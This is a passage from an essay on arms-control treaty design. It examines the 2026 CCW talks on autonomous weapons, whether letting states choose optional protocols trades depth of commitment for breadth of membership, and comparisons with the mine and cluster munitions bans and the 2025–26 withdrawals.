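Opinions of the result varied just as much. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had chaired the conference, described the result as a mandate to begin drafting and called it "a significant step forward" in the release that Ziegler quotes. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, reports that the United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, welcomed a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.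 The ICRC regretted the decision and repeated its call for a binding treaty.

The new mandate takes the phrase "elaborate, by consensus" almost unchanged from the one from 2021, but the experts must now elaborate "an instrument" rather than "possible measures", so they have to produce a single text. That is progress, though slow for five years' work, but the mandate postpones the question that divided the conference, whether the text would bind anyone.

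### Why block a protocol that no state has to accept?

Optional acceptance ought to make vetoes rare, because a government that dislikes a protocol can let the others adopt it and stay out. The United States, for example, let the conference adopt Protocol III in 1980 but did not accept it until 2009, and then only with a reservation. Israel, Japan and other parties have never accepted Protocol V, but none of them stopped the others from adopting it.

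Russia's objection in 2026 is more puzzling because it came so early. The 2:00 draft would have committed states only to negotiate an instrument by consensus, and it left the instrument's legal force undecided. Russia could have vetoed the finished text two years later. If it had allowed the text to be adopted as a protocol, it could have declined to accept it or accepted it with reservations.

States that could stay out of a protocol may still block it because they expect pressure to join later. Parties have usually accepted protocols adopted after they joined the Convention, and all five permanent members of the Security Council have accepted Protocol IV and the amended Protocol II. A Russian official could reasonably expect that Russia would face repeated pressure to accept a protocol on autonomous weapons once it was adopted. But any party could have blocked those earlier protocols and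 none did, so their acceptance is weak evidence about a protocol that Russia strongly opposed. Israel, South Korea and Türkiye have also stayed outside Protocol III for decades without obvious difficulty.

Stigma could matter even to a government that never joins, because a treaty ban can make a weapon harder to defend in public, sell abroad or finance. Russia told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have "big advantages" that could reduce harm in war, and a text listing prohibitions would undercut that argument. Its reported objection to the words "prohibitions and restrictions" fits this explanation well. Russia can hardly have been worried only about its own treaty obligations, since the instrument might not have been binding.

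Governments may also worry about customary law, which can bind a state that accepted no protocol. The International Court of Justice held in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969 that a treaty rule can become custom if states adopt it widely enough, including those whose interests it especially affects. This gives the leading developers of autonomous weapons some protection, because a rule they all reject is unlikely to meet that test. A state can also try to avoid being bound by objecting openly while a rule is forming. The United States made a simpler argument in 1982, when it called most of the Convention's rules new and contractual, meaning that they bind only states that accept them.

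That defence would not work as well against a protocol presented as an explanation of existing law. Several of the November drafts would have "codified" or "clarified" the laws of war, which already bind Russia and the United States. Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with those laws, but it wants each state to decide what form the control takes. If the parties agreed by consensus on what adequate control meant, critics could judge Russian forces by that standard even if Russia had not accepted the protocol. Russia did not give this reason, but it would explain why a government would care about the wording of an agreement it was free to refuse.

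Friction with allies is a more plausible reason for the United States to block a protocol than for Russia. An ally such as Belgium could accept a protocol that the United States had refused, and a ban on transfers could then stop Belgium from supplying parts for American weapons. No delegation is on record as raising this in 2026. The United States has also tolerated such differences before, since allies such as the United Kingdom accepted Protocol III well before it did. If Russia stayed out of a protocol, a European party would generally not have to observe it in a war with Russia, so Russia would gain little from letting its neighbours have one.

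The most directly supported explanation is that Russia wants to keep discussion of autonomous weapons inside the CCW. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that the Convention was "the best possible platform" and that discussing these weapons elsewhere would be "counterproductive". Russia would have no veto elsewhere. The General Assembly can adopt texts by majority vote, and a group of willing states can write its own treaty, as happened with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. While talks in Geneva continue, supporters of a treaty have a reason to wait, and governments that would rather not take a side can say that the matter is being dealt with.

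This also helps explain why Russia agreed to any mandate. Without one, supporters would have had little reason to stay in the talks. A mandate to negotiate binding prohibitions would have made a veto in 2028 much more conspicuous, because one country would have been refusing a finished text. "Elaborate" avoids both problems, though it may not have persuaded everyone to stay. The title of the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) ends with a call to "take the issue elsewhere", and Løvold draws the same conclusion.

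The explanation may be more mundane. Delegates told one another in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. If so, some of the night's drafting was a search for a word that the delegation was allowed to accept. This does not explain why Moscow considered "negotiations" unacceptable.

Russia and the United States both seem to have cared about whether the rules existed, and the right to refuse a protocol does not stop it from existing. In September, Russia argued that the rules were unnecessary for anyone. A government concerned only with its own obligations could have said that it would not join and let the others go ahead. The American proposal for five years of work on guidelines also concerned what the parties as a group should produce. These public positions are poor evidence of motive, however, since no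 government will say that it fears stigma.

States adopted Protocol V in 2003 partly because it bans no weapon, so a government could stay out without appearing to use something the rest of the world had condemned.

### The case for consensus

Defenders of consensus usually argue that rules on weapons achieve little unless the states that have those weapons accept them. A majority could write a strict protocol on autonomous weapons, but it would not bind Russia, the United States or any other power that voted against it. In a war with one of those powers, it would generally not bind the states that had accepted it either. Consensus forces the majority to find wording that those powers can tolerate. The United Kingdom made a similar argument in September when it asked for a way forward that would command broad support.

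The Convention's record partly supports this. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all accepted the amended Protocol II and Protocol IV, which the parties adopted by consensus. The experts' report of September 2026 also supports it. Russia said human control was important but wanted each state to choose its own methods, yet it let through a text that calls for control and specifies how armed forces should exercise it. A vote would have produced a stronger text, but without Russia's agreement to any of it.

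But even under consensus, the powers can weaken a protocol during the talks and then decline to accept it, as the United States did for 29 years with Protocol III, which it had helped to write. The other parties are then left with weaker rules that don't bind the state they weakened them for. A state has less claim to a veto when it is free to stay out. In a package treaty that every member had to accept, a veto would protect a government from obligations it had refused, but in the CCW, Article 4 already provides that protection.

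Letting a large majority adopt new protocols while dissenters stay out would therefore be coherent. If at least 86 of the 98 states that supported a binding instrument in November are parties, they already make up two-thirds of the membership. Under such a rule, they could have adopted a protocol without placing new treaty obligations on Russia or the United States.

There are two serious objections to adopting protocols by vote. Governments that lost a vote might stop attending, or leave the Convention on a year's notice, and supporters of a treaty would then lose the one forum where they can regularly question Russian, American and Chinese officials about these weapons. The parties would also have to agree to vote, and because they adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, any government that wanted to keep its veto could block the change. Supporters could try the two-thirds reading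 of Article 8 at a conference called by a majority, but opponents would probably boycott it. Supporters would then have little reason to prefer a CCW protocol to a separate treaty.

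## Whether choice trades depth for membership: the theory

A government that can reject the protocols it dislikes has less reason to stay out of the Convention, but also less reason to accept a rule that would require it to give something up. Political scientists and lawyers disagree about how large these effects are, and to some extent about what "depth" means.

### Three things called depth

Writers on treaties use the word for three things that often diverge:

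- Strictness is how much the text demands. The amended Protocol II, which sets standards for detecting mines, is stricter than the 1980 version.
- The number of parts accepted is how much of the treaty a state has taken on. Cuba has accepted all five protocols and Monaco two.
- Change in behaviour is the difference the treaty makes to what a state does.

How much a protocol changes a state's behavior depends on the state as well as the wording. Protocol IV bans blinding lasers outright, but this changes nothing for a state that never planned to have any, and a state without an army can accept every protocol and do nothing differently. Protocol V is loosely worded, yet it can commit a party to years of clearing shells.

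Only a change in behaviour protects anyone from a weapon, but it is the hardest of these things to measure. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines depth as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so the article suggests estimating it from a state's conduct when it signed or from the trend before then. The two estimates can differ a lot. If an army was already replacing its old mines with self-destructing ones, comparing its later stocks with those on the day of signing would credit the treaty with the change, but comparing them with the earlier trend would not.

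### Four states and three parts

An invented example shows how the rule for joining can affect depth and membership. North, South, East and West are considering a treaty with parts A, B and C. Each government scores each part by the expected gains from accepting it, such as goodwill abroad, minus the expected losses. It then picks the combination of parts with the highest total score among those the rule permits, and joins if that total is above zero.

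| State | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| South | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| East | 1 | −0.5 | −3 | −2.5 |
| West | 1 | −3 | −3 | −5 |

The next table shows what each state accepts under free choice, a minimum of two parts, and a package.

| Rule | North | South | East | West | Members | Acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | A, B | A, C | A | A | 4 | 6 |
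| Minimum of two | A, B | A, C | A, B | – | 3 | 6 |
| Package | A, B, C | A, B, C | – | – | 2 | 6 |

With free choice, all four states join because each gains something from A. If they must accept at least two parts, East has to add another. It adds B, which hurts it less than C would, and joins because A and B together are still worth 0.5 to it. West stays out because even its best pair would leave it with a loss of 2. With a package, North accepts C, on which it loses 2, because it gains 4 from A and B together. South accepts B, on which it also loses 2, because it gains 3 from A and C together.

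Each rule produces six acceptances, but some demand more of states than others. Under free choice, no state accepts a part it dislikes. The minimum of two produces one unwelcome acceptance (East's of B), and the package produces two. The package would have the most depth and the fewest members if states changed their behaviour only for parts they disliked. This doesn't always hold, because a government may welcome a part that helps it change its own army's habits. But a negative score is at least a sign that the part would burden the state.

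Free choice and the package also differ in how many states they connect. Suppose that, as in the CCW, a part generally applied only between states that had both accepted it. Under free choice, A would apply in all six pairs of states, and B and C in none. Under the package, all three parts would apply, but only between North and South.

Small changes in the scores can change the result:

| Change | Free choice | Minimum of two | Package |
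|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 members, 6 acceptances | 3 members, 6 acceptances | 2 members, 6 acceptances |
| B costs East 1.5, not 0.5 | 4 members, 6 acceptances | 2 members, 4 acceptances | 2 members, 6 acceptances |
| C costs North 5, not 2 | 4 members, 6 acceptances | 3 members, 6 acceptances | 1 member, 3 acceptances |
| A is worth 4 to East, not 1 | 4 members, 6 acceptances | 3 members, 6 acceptances | 3 members, 9 acceptances |

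If B is slightly more burdensome for East, the two-protocol minimum does worst, because East stays out and North and South accept nothing extra. If C is much more burdensome for North, the package collapses. If East wants A badly enough, the package produces 50 percent more acceptances than free choice and loses only West.

In an example like this, loosening the rule never reduces membership. A state that would join the package could still accept every protocol under the minimum of two or free choice, so it would join under those rules too. The total number of acceptances can rise or fall, depending on how much reluctant states want the protocols they like. Drafters seldom know how much states want them, and governments have reason to hide it.

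### Trading unwelcome parts for welcome ones

A package relies on what negotiators call issue linkage, which ties separate matters together so that a state accepts something it dislikes to get something it wants. This works on North and South because each gains enough from the other parts to make up for the one it dislikes. It can't work on West, which would lose 6 on B and C and gain only 1 on A.

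By their own scores, North and South would both rather choose freely. North gets 4 from free choice and 2 from the package, while South gets 3 and 1. They would want the package only if each also benefited when the other accepted more. Suppose North gains 3 if South accepts B, and South gains 3 if North accepts C. The package is then worth 5 to North and 4 to South, so both prefer it to free choice.

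But each state would do even better by dropping its own unwelcome part while the other kept its own. North would then get 7, and South in the same position would get 6. If the treaty lets them choose, each drops its unwelcome part and they go back to 4 and 3. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. A package prevents it when the states join, though either could still cheat afterwards.

The main loss from free choice in this example therefore comes from the two most willing states. East and West would have stayed out of a package, so their acceptance of A alone is a gain. North and South would have accepted the whole package, but free choice lets each drop part of it.

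Powerful states can also use a package to pressure others. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, describes how the United States and the European Communities ended the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization in the mid-1990s by withdrawing from the old trade agreement, which had special provisions for developing countries, and ratifying the new agreements as a "single undertaking". This forced developing countries to accept a broad package that favoured American and European interests. In the four-state example, if each state lost 3 by staying out, East would join the package despite losing 2.5 on it.

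The CCW's negotiators had no comparable threat to make. A state outside the Convention loses no export market, and in wartime it can claim a protocol's protection under Article 7(2) by accepting and applying that protocol. So a single package of weapons rules would have had to attract states by its contents.

### Why good compliance can mean shallow rules

States keep most of their treaty commitments with little enforcement. In the early 1990s, scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded that treaty bodies should treat violations mainly as problems to solve through advice, openness and technical help, rather than as offences to punish.

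Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to make and rarely negotiate ones they expect to break. They compared the optimists to a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because school orchestras make no more mistakes in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75%, although those orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Their model of two states cutting tariffs from 100% shows why deeper rules need more enforcement. As the agreed cut grows, so does the benefit of the treaty, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut above about 37%. The figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the pattern should hold wherever a state gains by breaking a rule that others keep.

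Some of their evidence came from arms control. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in the 1970s, froze the number of American and Soviet land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none. Its successor would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50–70%. By contrast, the naval treaty signed in Washington after the First World War set ambitious limits on warships, and its members broke them. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%.

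The Soviet–American cuts at the end of the Cold War fit the theory less well, since they were deep and had little enforcement behind them. Downs and colleagues acknowledged this but doubted that the cuts were as deep as they looked, because the comparison was with a Soviet political system that no longer existed. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because one could discount almost any deep agreement by arguing that its members had already changed.

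The CCW has almost no enforcement, and states can select easy rules at two stages. The parties adopt only texts that none of them will veto, and each then accepts the protocols that suit it. The 121 acceptances of Protocol I, which required states to give up almost nothing, are therefore very weak evidence of depth. Protocol III is a better test because an air force might gain something by breaking it, and several states with strong air forces have declined it.

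### Starting small

If reluctant states would weaken the rules, supporters can leave those states out at first. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that this helps explain why many organisations start with few members and expand later. Starting small should also lead to deeper cooperation than starting with every state.

Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) illustrates the reasoning with eleven states that share a body of water, ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. If all eleven vote by simple majority on a single limit for everybody, they adopt the limit the sixth state prefers. If only the five states that want the least pollution form the group, they adopt the third state's preferred limit, which is much stricter. The group can admit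 the others later, once those states are willing to accept something close to that limit.

*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, distinguishes the trade-off between depth and membership that negotiators face when they found an organisation from one that may appear as it gains members. An organisation that works by consensus seems especially exposed to the later trade-off, since each new member brings another veto. By contrast, Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, expect the trade-off in initial regional trade agreements but not in later ones.

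Admitting states in stages protects an agreement's depth only if reluctant states are absent when the others write the original text, as they were for the Ottawa Convention on mines. The CCW allows a later version of this, since only a protocol's own parties can amend it, and a willing group could tighten the rules before admitting other states on those terms. But reluctant states can still veto the protocol's original text.

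### When states may take on different commitments

Gilligan argues that the trade-off arises because every state must obey the same limit, as in the eleven-state example. If limits could differ, two states willing to pollute very little would gain nothing by relaxing their own limits to attract a third state that is not, because the third wants a high limit only for itself.

In his model, *z* is the amount of pollution a state would choose for itself and *x* is the amount it produces. A state's loss is (*x* − *z*)² plus the square of each other state's pollution, so it loses when it departs from its preferred level and when any other state pollutes. One state proposes a treaty that sets a pollution level for each member. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round, and a different state may make the next proposal.

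Gilligan works this out for five states. Four would each produce 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and the fifth would produce 2.

| Pollution from | No treaty | Treaty with all five | Treaty without the heavy polluter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer | 1 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of three other states | 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| The heavy polluter | 2 | 1.34 | 2 |
| All five | 6 | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Including the heavy polluter makes the treaty deeper overall as well as larger. Three of the other states cut more because the polluter's reduction from 2 to 1.34 is worth so much to them that they will accept very low levels for themselves in return. The proposer uses part of this gain to keep its own level slightly higher.

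This supports giving states different commitments, which is not quite the same as letting them choose. The heavy polluter must still cut by a third, and it would prefer to stay out while the others cut, which would reduce its loss from 0.74 to 0.55. It signs only because the model requires unanimity, so its refusal would leave everyone without a treaty for that round. Gilligan calls this rule a limitation of the model. By contrast, a state that declines an adopted CCW protocol does not stop the others from applying it.

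A state outside a CCW protocol generally cannot claim its protection in a war, which discourages free riding. Gilligan chose to model pollution because cooperation is harder when nobody can keep outsiders from enjoying cleaner water. He expects his result to hold where members can exclude outsiders, though he did not model such a case. The CCW's deterrent to free riding is weaker in practice if armies train their soldiers to follow the same rules against every enemy.

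Within a single protocol, the rules are mostly the same for everyone, so the trade-off between depth and membership can return. Amended Protocol II offered one way to avoid it by letting states delay compliance with some of its mine standards.

A treaty could go further and offer each state its own terms. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, argue that offering one agreement to all states wastes incentives, because the burden of complying differs among them, but that many tailored agreements take more work to negotiate. Optional protocols are a compromise that limits the negotiating, since the parties write each text once and each state chooses which protocols to accept. The choice is crude, though, because a state that objects to one article must refuse the whole protocol or attach a reservation, as the United States did with Protocol III.

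### Flexibility as insurance

Governments also hesitate to join treaties because they can't foresee the burdens of membership. Helfer compares clauses that let a state leave or suspend a treaty to insurance policies. A government that knows it can leave if membership goes badly is more willing to join and to agree to demanding rules, so flexibility could increase both breadth and depth.

After joining, a state may use an easy exit whenever a rule becomes inconvenient, and other states that expect this will put less effort into complying. Negotiators therefore have to make leaving possible but not too easy. In data first published in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. They involved only 191 of the 5,416 treaties he examined, so states withdraw regularly, but from a small share of treaties.

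Helfer lists splitting an agreement into several treaties or parts as one way to make it flexible. The option to decline a protocol is better described as "insurance" when the protocol is written after a state joins the CCW. A state that joined in 1983 could not know that others would write rules on explosive remnants twenty years later, but it knew that no such rules would bind it without its consent. The term is misleading for protocols that already exist when a state joins, because the government can read the text and estimate the burden it would avoid by leaving the protocol out.

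The Convention also lets parties withdraw, which is the more usual protection against rules that prove too burdensome. No party seems to have done so, perhaps because the rules have proved tolerable or because they demand too little to make leaving worthwhile. If the right to withdraw was enough to reassure states, also letting them refuse protocols when they joined may have attracted few extra members.

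### Opting in and opting out

Galbraith (2013), in *Treaty Options*, found that whether states have to opt in to a rule or opt out of it strongly affects whether they accept it. This finding conflicts with all the arguments above, in which a state weighs advantages and disadvantages and so should accept a rule it wants either way.

Some treaties let parties opt in to having the International Court of Justice settle disputes, and only a small percentage do. Others give the court this power unless a party opts out, and 80% of parties don't opt out. These figures come from a summary of Galbraith's article by Hyvarinen, in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*. The United Nations climate convention has an opt-in clause, which only the Netherlands had used at the time.

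Part of the explanation may be psychological, since people tend to stay with the default and dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain. Broude (2015), in *International Law as Behavior Symposium*, applies this to trade in services. Some agreements open only the sectors a government lists, so each entry feels like a concession, while others open every sector except those listed, so each entry feels like something saved. The two methods could produce the same legal result, yet negotiators on one services agreement often spent longer on the method of listing than on the sectors themselves.

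Broude also points out that treaty negotiators design choices that they or their successors will face, which is a reason for caution about Galbraith's comparison. Governments that don't want the court's jurisdiction will press for an opt-in clause, and those that can't get one may stay out of the treaty. Some of the gap between the two kinds of treaty may therefore reflect what states already wanted. Still, the gap is very large, and Hyvarinen reports that it remains hard to explain after allowing for other factors.

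Under the CCW's opt-in wording, a joining state must name each protocol it accepts. Under an opt-out rule, it would be bound by every existing protocol except those it listed. This would probably have made no difference to the United States, which objected specifically to Protocol III. It might have mattered for Benin, whose thirty-year delay in adding protocols looks more like neglect than opposition.

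Galbraith advises negotiators who want robust treaties to avoid opt-in clauses and use opt-out clauses or ordinary reservations, with optional protocols as a last resort. Among human rights treaties, however, states mostly join optional protocols at much higher rates than they use opt-in clauses in a treaty's main text. This may be because a separate protocol, with its own signing ceremony and list of parties, receives more attention than a clause near the end of a long document. This evidence suggests that the CCW's designers chose a weak default by binding states only to the protocols they opt into, but that putting the options in separate protocols was a fairly good choice.

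### Membership without the costs

Critics of choice argue that it lets a government claim membership while avoiding the rules it would find burdensome. In the four-state example, West becomes a party by accepting only A, a part it likes. It can then call itself a member in good standing, attend the meetings and point to its record when others criticise its weapons. Under a package, West would stay outside and have to explain why.

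States do seem to use their freedom to opt out where rules are demanding. A United Nations report on reservations to treaties observes that governments especially want to keep the power to reject or adapt rules when the subject is sensitive or the obligations are exceptionally heavy. If so, states avoid the commitments that would have changed their behaviour the most. Under the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants, for example, Australia had accepted none of the 20 substances that the parties added to the original list, while India had accepted eight and China eleven, according to *Treaty amendment procedures*.

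Letting states choose which parts of a treaty to accept may also weaken the bargain. Koh (1982), in *Reservations to Multilateral Treaties*, describes the law on reservations as setting one state's wish to depart from the terms against the general agreement. A government that made a concession in one part of a treaty to win another has reason to object when its partners keep their gains but drop their concessions. A government that foresees this will concede less when negotiating the treaty.

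But the same United Nations report gives a reasonable argument for choice: uniform rules may not meet the needs of states in very different situations. And the complaint about West matters only if West would otherwise have accepted more. If it would have stayed out of any stricter treaty, the other states lose only some ability to embarrass it when it accepts A. The CCW's depositary also publishes which protocols each state has accepted, so other states can easily tell when a government exaggerates its commitment.

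The critics have a stronger case about states like North and South, which would have accepted more protocols under a package. It is hard to tell how many parties to the CCW are in that position. The United States might have been, since it could have joined with a reservation to Protocol III instead of leaving it out. The 24 states that joined with only some of the protocols and never added others include some that would have accepted all of them and some that would have stayed out, but it is impossible to tell which from the treaty lists.

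### When a part's value depends on who else accepts it

The four-state example gives every part a fixed score, so under free choice South accepts C and values it at 2 even though no other state accepts it. Simple arguments for and against choice rest on much the same assumption, that a government can decide what a rule is worth to it without knowing who else will accept it.

This is reasonable for a rule that a state would follow anyway, or for a duty to clear shells from its own territory. It is much less reasonable for a limit on weapons that an enemy could keep using, or for a CCW protocol that generally applies in a war only if the enemy has accepted it too.

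Suppose that South gains 2 from accepting C if North also accepts it, but loses 0.5 if no other state does. With free choice South now accepts only A, and the total falls from six acceptances to five. The package still produces six, because South knows that North will also be bound by C. Gilligan's model includes part of this interdependence, since states cut their own pollution in exchange for cuts by others. But a state's loss from its own cut is the same whatever the others do, whereas a state can lose far more by giving up a weapon if its rival keeps one.

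## What other treaties show about choice, membership and depth

Anti-personnel mines are the closest comparison, because a state can limit them by accepting the CCW's amended Protocol II or by joining the 1997 Ottawa Convention, a package treaty that bans them. The Ottawa Convention is much stricter, yet it has about one and a half times as many parties as the protocol.

### Two treaties on the same mines

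| | Amended Protocol II (1996) | Mine ban (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Use of anti-personnel mines | Allowed if detectable, and either self-destructing or inside marked, guarded areas | Never allowed |
| Stockpiles | Allowed | Parties must destroy them within four years |
| Clearance | After the fighting stops | Within ten years, unless the other parties extend the deadline |
| Anti-vehicle mines and booby-traps | Covered | Not covered |
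| Reservations | Allowed | Forbidden |
| War against a state outside the treaty | Generally does not apply | Applies |
| Parties | 107 (March 2025) | 162 (November 2026) |
| China, India, Pakistan, Russia, United States | All parties | None is a party |

At the CCW's first Review Conference, about twenty states wanted a total ban on anti-personnel mines. By its end in May 1996 about forty did, according to Mathews, and some others favoured a ban but settled for a stronger protocol because a ban could not win consensus. Nineteen months later, 122 states signed a treaty banning the mines. Because the Geneva talks required consensus, they produced only what the most reluctant governments would accept, although most governments would have accepted far stricter rules.

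Some of those governments did not want a ban at first. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) recounts that in October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited states to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. A campaign by private organisations won the Nobel Peace Prize shortly before the signing. Models of treaty membership usually take each government's preferences as given, but campaigning and the example of other states seem to have changed what many governments wanted within two years.

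The treaty has more parties than the protocol despite its stricter rules, so stricter rules do not always attract fewer states. Strictness does help explain which states are missing from the treaty. The five military powers in the table accepted the protocol, which lets them keep their mines, but refused the treaty, which would have required them to destroy them. The protocol therefore reaches states with some of the largest arsenals.

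It is less clear how much the protocol changes their conduct. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), part of the anti-mine campaign's annual survey, reports extensive use by two states outside the mine ban, Myanmar and Russia. Myanmar has joined neither treaty, but Russia is a party to the protocol. Laying mines does not in itself breach the protocol, which is partly why Russia's membership is hard to count as a success.

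The size of the mine ban's membership also deserves less weight. Sean Watts, a law professor at the US military academy, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals* (2025) that many parties faced no serious threat of invasion when they joined, or had allies that could still use mines. His example is the Marshall Islands, which ratified in March 2025. It has no regular armed forces or land borders, and leaves its defence to the United States.

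Lebanon, a harder case, acceded to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention on 1 May 2026, with effect from 1 November, according to the *Lebanon* page on the convention's website. The ban is relevant to Lebanon, which has a recent history of war and much contaminated land. But an article by Brigadier General Ziad Rizkallah of the Lebanese Army presents the decision as turning long-standing practice into a legal commitment. If so, accession added little depth, at least at first.

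Other parties did give something up. Global Rift, citing Landmine Monitor figures, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. Some of those mines were old and due for disposal, but the total could not have been that high if the treaty had attracted only states with nothing to give up.

The mine ban may also owe some of its success to the CCW. The states that negotiated it could do without the military powers partly because those powers had already agreed on weaker rules in Geneva, which they later accepted. A state can join both treaties, and many have. Together, the two work much like one agreement with optional parts, in which Russia and the United States accept a set of restrictions and states willing to go further accept a complete ban. The main difference is that reluctant states could not veto the ban.

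### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. No CCW protocol restricts their use, though Protocol V includes duties to clear up explosives that fail to go off. In November 2011 the CCW's parties considered a protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed most newer ones. The United States supported it, but about fifty states, many of them already committed to a complete ban, blocked the weaker text.

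That complete ban is the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, a package treaty. It had 112 parties in July 2026, sixteen fewer than the CCW had in March 2025. Another twelve states had signed it without ratifying, according to the convention's *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026). The mine ban's membership is evidence against the trade-off. The cluster munitions ban's smaller membership seems to support it, but the comparison with the CCW is a poor one because a state can join the CCW without accepting any limit on cluster munitions.

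The same review lists 18 states outside the ban that make cluster munitions or reserve the right to. They include Brazil, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States, as well as Türkiye, which says it has stopped making them. Fourteen of the 18 are parties to the CCW, which does not ban cluster munitions. The other four are Egypt, Iran, Myanmar and North Korea.

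Under the ban, all 41 parties that had stockpiles have destroyed them, eliminating nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions containing 179 million smaller explosives. Twenty non-parties regularly vote for the United Nations General Assembly's annual resolution on the ban, which commits them to nothing. They include China and Singapore, which are both on the list of 18 producers.

In 2011 the states with the deepest commitments, rather than the reluctant states that usually draw complaints, vetoed a shallow protocol on cluster munitions. They probably feared that it would make newer cluster munitions respectable. Their veto kept the ban's message clear but left the 14 producers in the CCW with no treaty limits on which cluster munitions they may use. It is doubtful that the protocol would have restrained those producers, given how many weapons it would still have allowed.

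### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the cluster munitions ban on 6 March 2025, becoming the first state to leave a humanitarian treaty banning an entire class of weapons. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that within a year Lithuania and four other states had also left the mine ban, the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

| State | Joined the mine ban | Left the mine ban | Amended Protocol II | Cluster munitions ban |
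|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 December 2025 | Party | Never joined |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 December 2025 | Party | Never joined |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 December 2025 | Party | Left in March 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 January 2026 | Party | Never joined |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 February 2026 | Party | Never joined |

All five appear to remain bound by the amended Protocol II. The United Nations' *List of States Which Have Notified the Depositary of Their Consent* (2003) includes Finland and the three Baltic states, and Poland accepted the protocol in October 2003. Lithuania confirmed its commitment to the amended protocol in its notice of withdrawal from the mine ban, which the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025) reproduces. It promised fences, warning signs, monitoring, records of mined areas and prompt clearance after the fighting, all of which are close to what the protocol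 already requires.

The states that left the mine ban are therefore still bound by the protocol's restrictions, which Russia has also accepted. They may now lay anti-personnel mines along their borders within those limits. If the mine ban had replaced the CCW's rules instead of existing beside them, these states would have no treaty limits specifically on mines.

The five withdrew because of Russia. Lithuania argued that its security had fundamentally deteriorated since 2003, that mines would slow an invading army, and that Ukraine's membership of the mine ban had not kept Russian mines off its land. Six NATO members have a land border with Russia, and only Norway is still in the ban. The other five were only 3% of the 166 states bound by the treaty before they left, but the ban had become a real sacrifice for them.

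The mine ban's withdrawal rules may have hastened the five states' departure. Withdrawal takes six months, but it cannot take effect while the state is at war. In *Legality and Reality*, Delval and Rogers (2026) argue that the five wanted to leave while they lawfully could, having seen that Ukraine could not. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. It argued that nobody could have foreseen its circumstances when it joined. Delval and Rogers find this difficult to sustain because the treaty exists to restrain mine use in war.

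Negotiators usually want leaving a treaty to be difficult when it would do the most harm. In this case, the rule gave threatened governments a reason to leave early, before they knew whether they would need the weapon. The CCW also keeps a state bound during a war, so a demanding protocol could lead states to leave early too.

These exits also provide unusually good evidence of depth, because they have begun to show what Lithuania does without the ban. The Lithuanian public broadcaster LRT (2025) reported a deputy defence minister saying that the country would order tens of thousands of anti-personnel mines. Lithuania and Finland also planned to produce mines for themselves and Ukraine. The treaty was presumably preventing at least some of this. But the evidence covers only five states in one security crisis, and Lithuania is unlikely to have wanted so many mines in 2010.

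The planned supplies to Ukraine show a disadvantage of treaties that states must accept whole. Finland and Lithuania wanted mines for their own defence, but to get them they had to leave the entire treaty, including its ban on transfers. If its parts had been optional, they might have dropped the ban on use and kept the other bans. Amended Protocol II partly fills this gap by forbidding the transfer of mines that may never lawfully be used and the supply of any mines to non-state armed groups.

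But if states had been able to choose from the start, some would never have accepted the ban on using mines. Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, under the same all-or-nothing terms, and for more than a decade neither could keep an arsenal of mines. Optional parts would probably have led states to withdraw from less of the treaty, but also to commit to less at the start. Nobody knows how many of the 162 current parties would have taken the easier terms.

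### Treaties with a required minimum

Other treaties, like the CCW, let states choose which parts to accept but set a minimum. These treaties deal with pollution and social rights, so they offer limited evidence about weapons, but they show different ways of writing the rule.

| Treaty | What every member accepts | What members choose |
|---|---|---|
| CCW (1980) | General articles | At least two protocols |
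| Barcelona Convention (1976) | General articles on Mediterranean pollution | At least one protocol |
| ILO Convention 102 (1952) | General rules on social security | At least three of nine branches, including one from a list of five |
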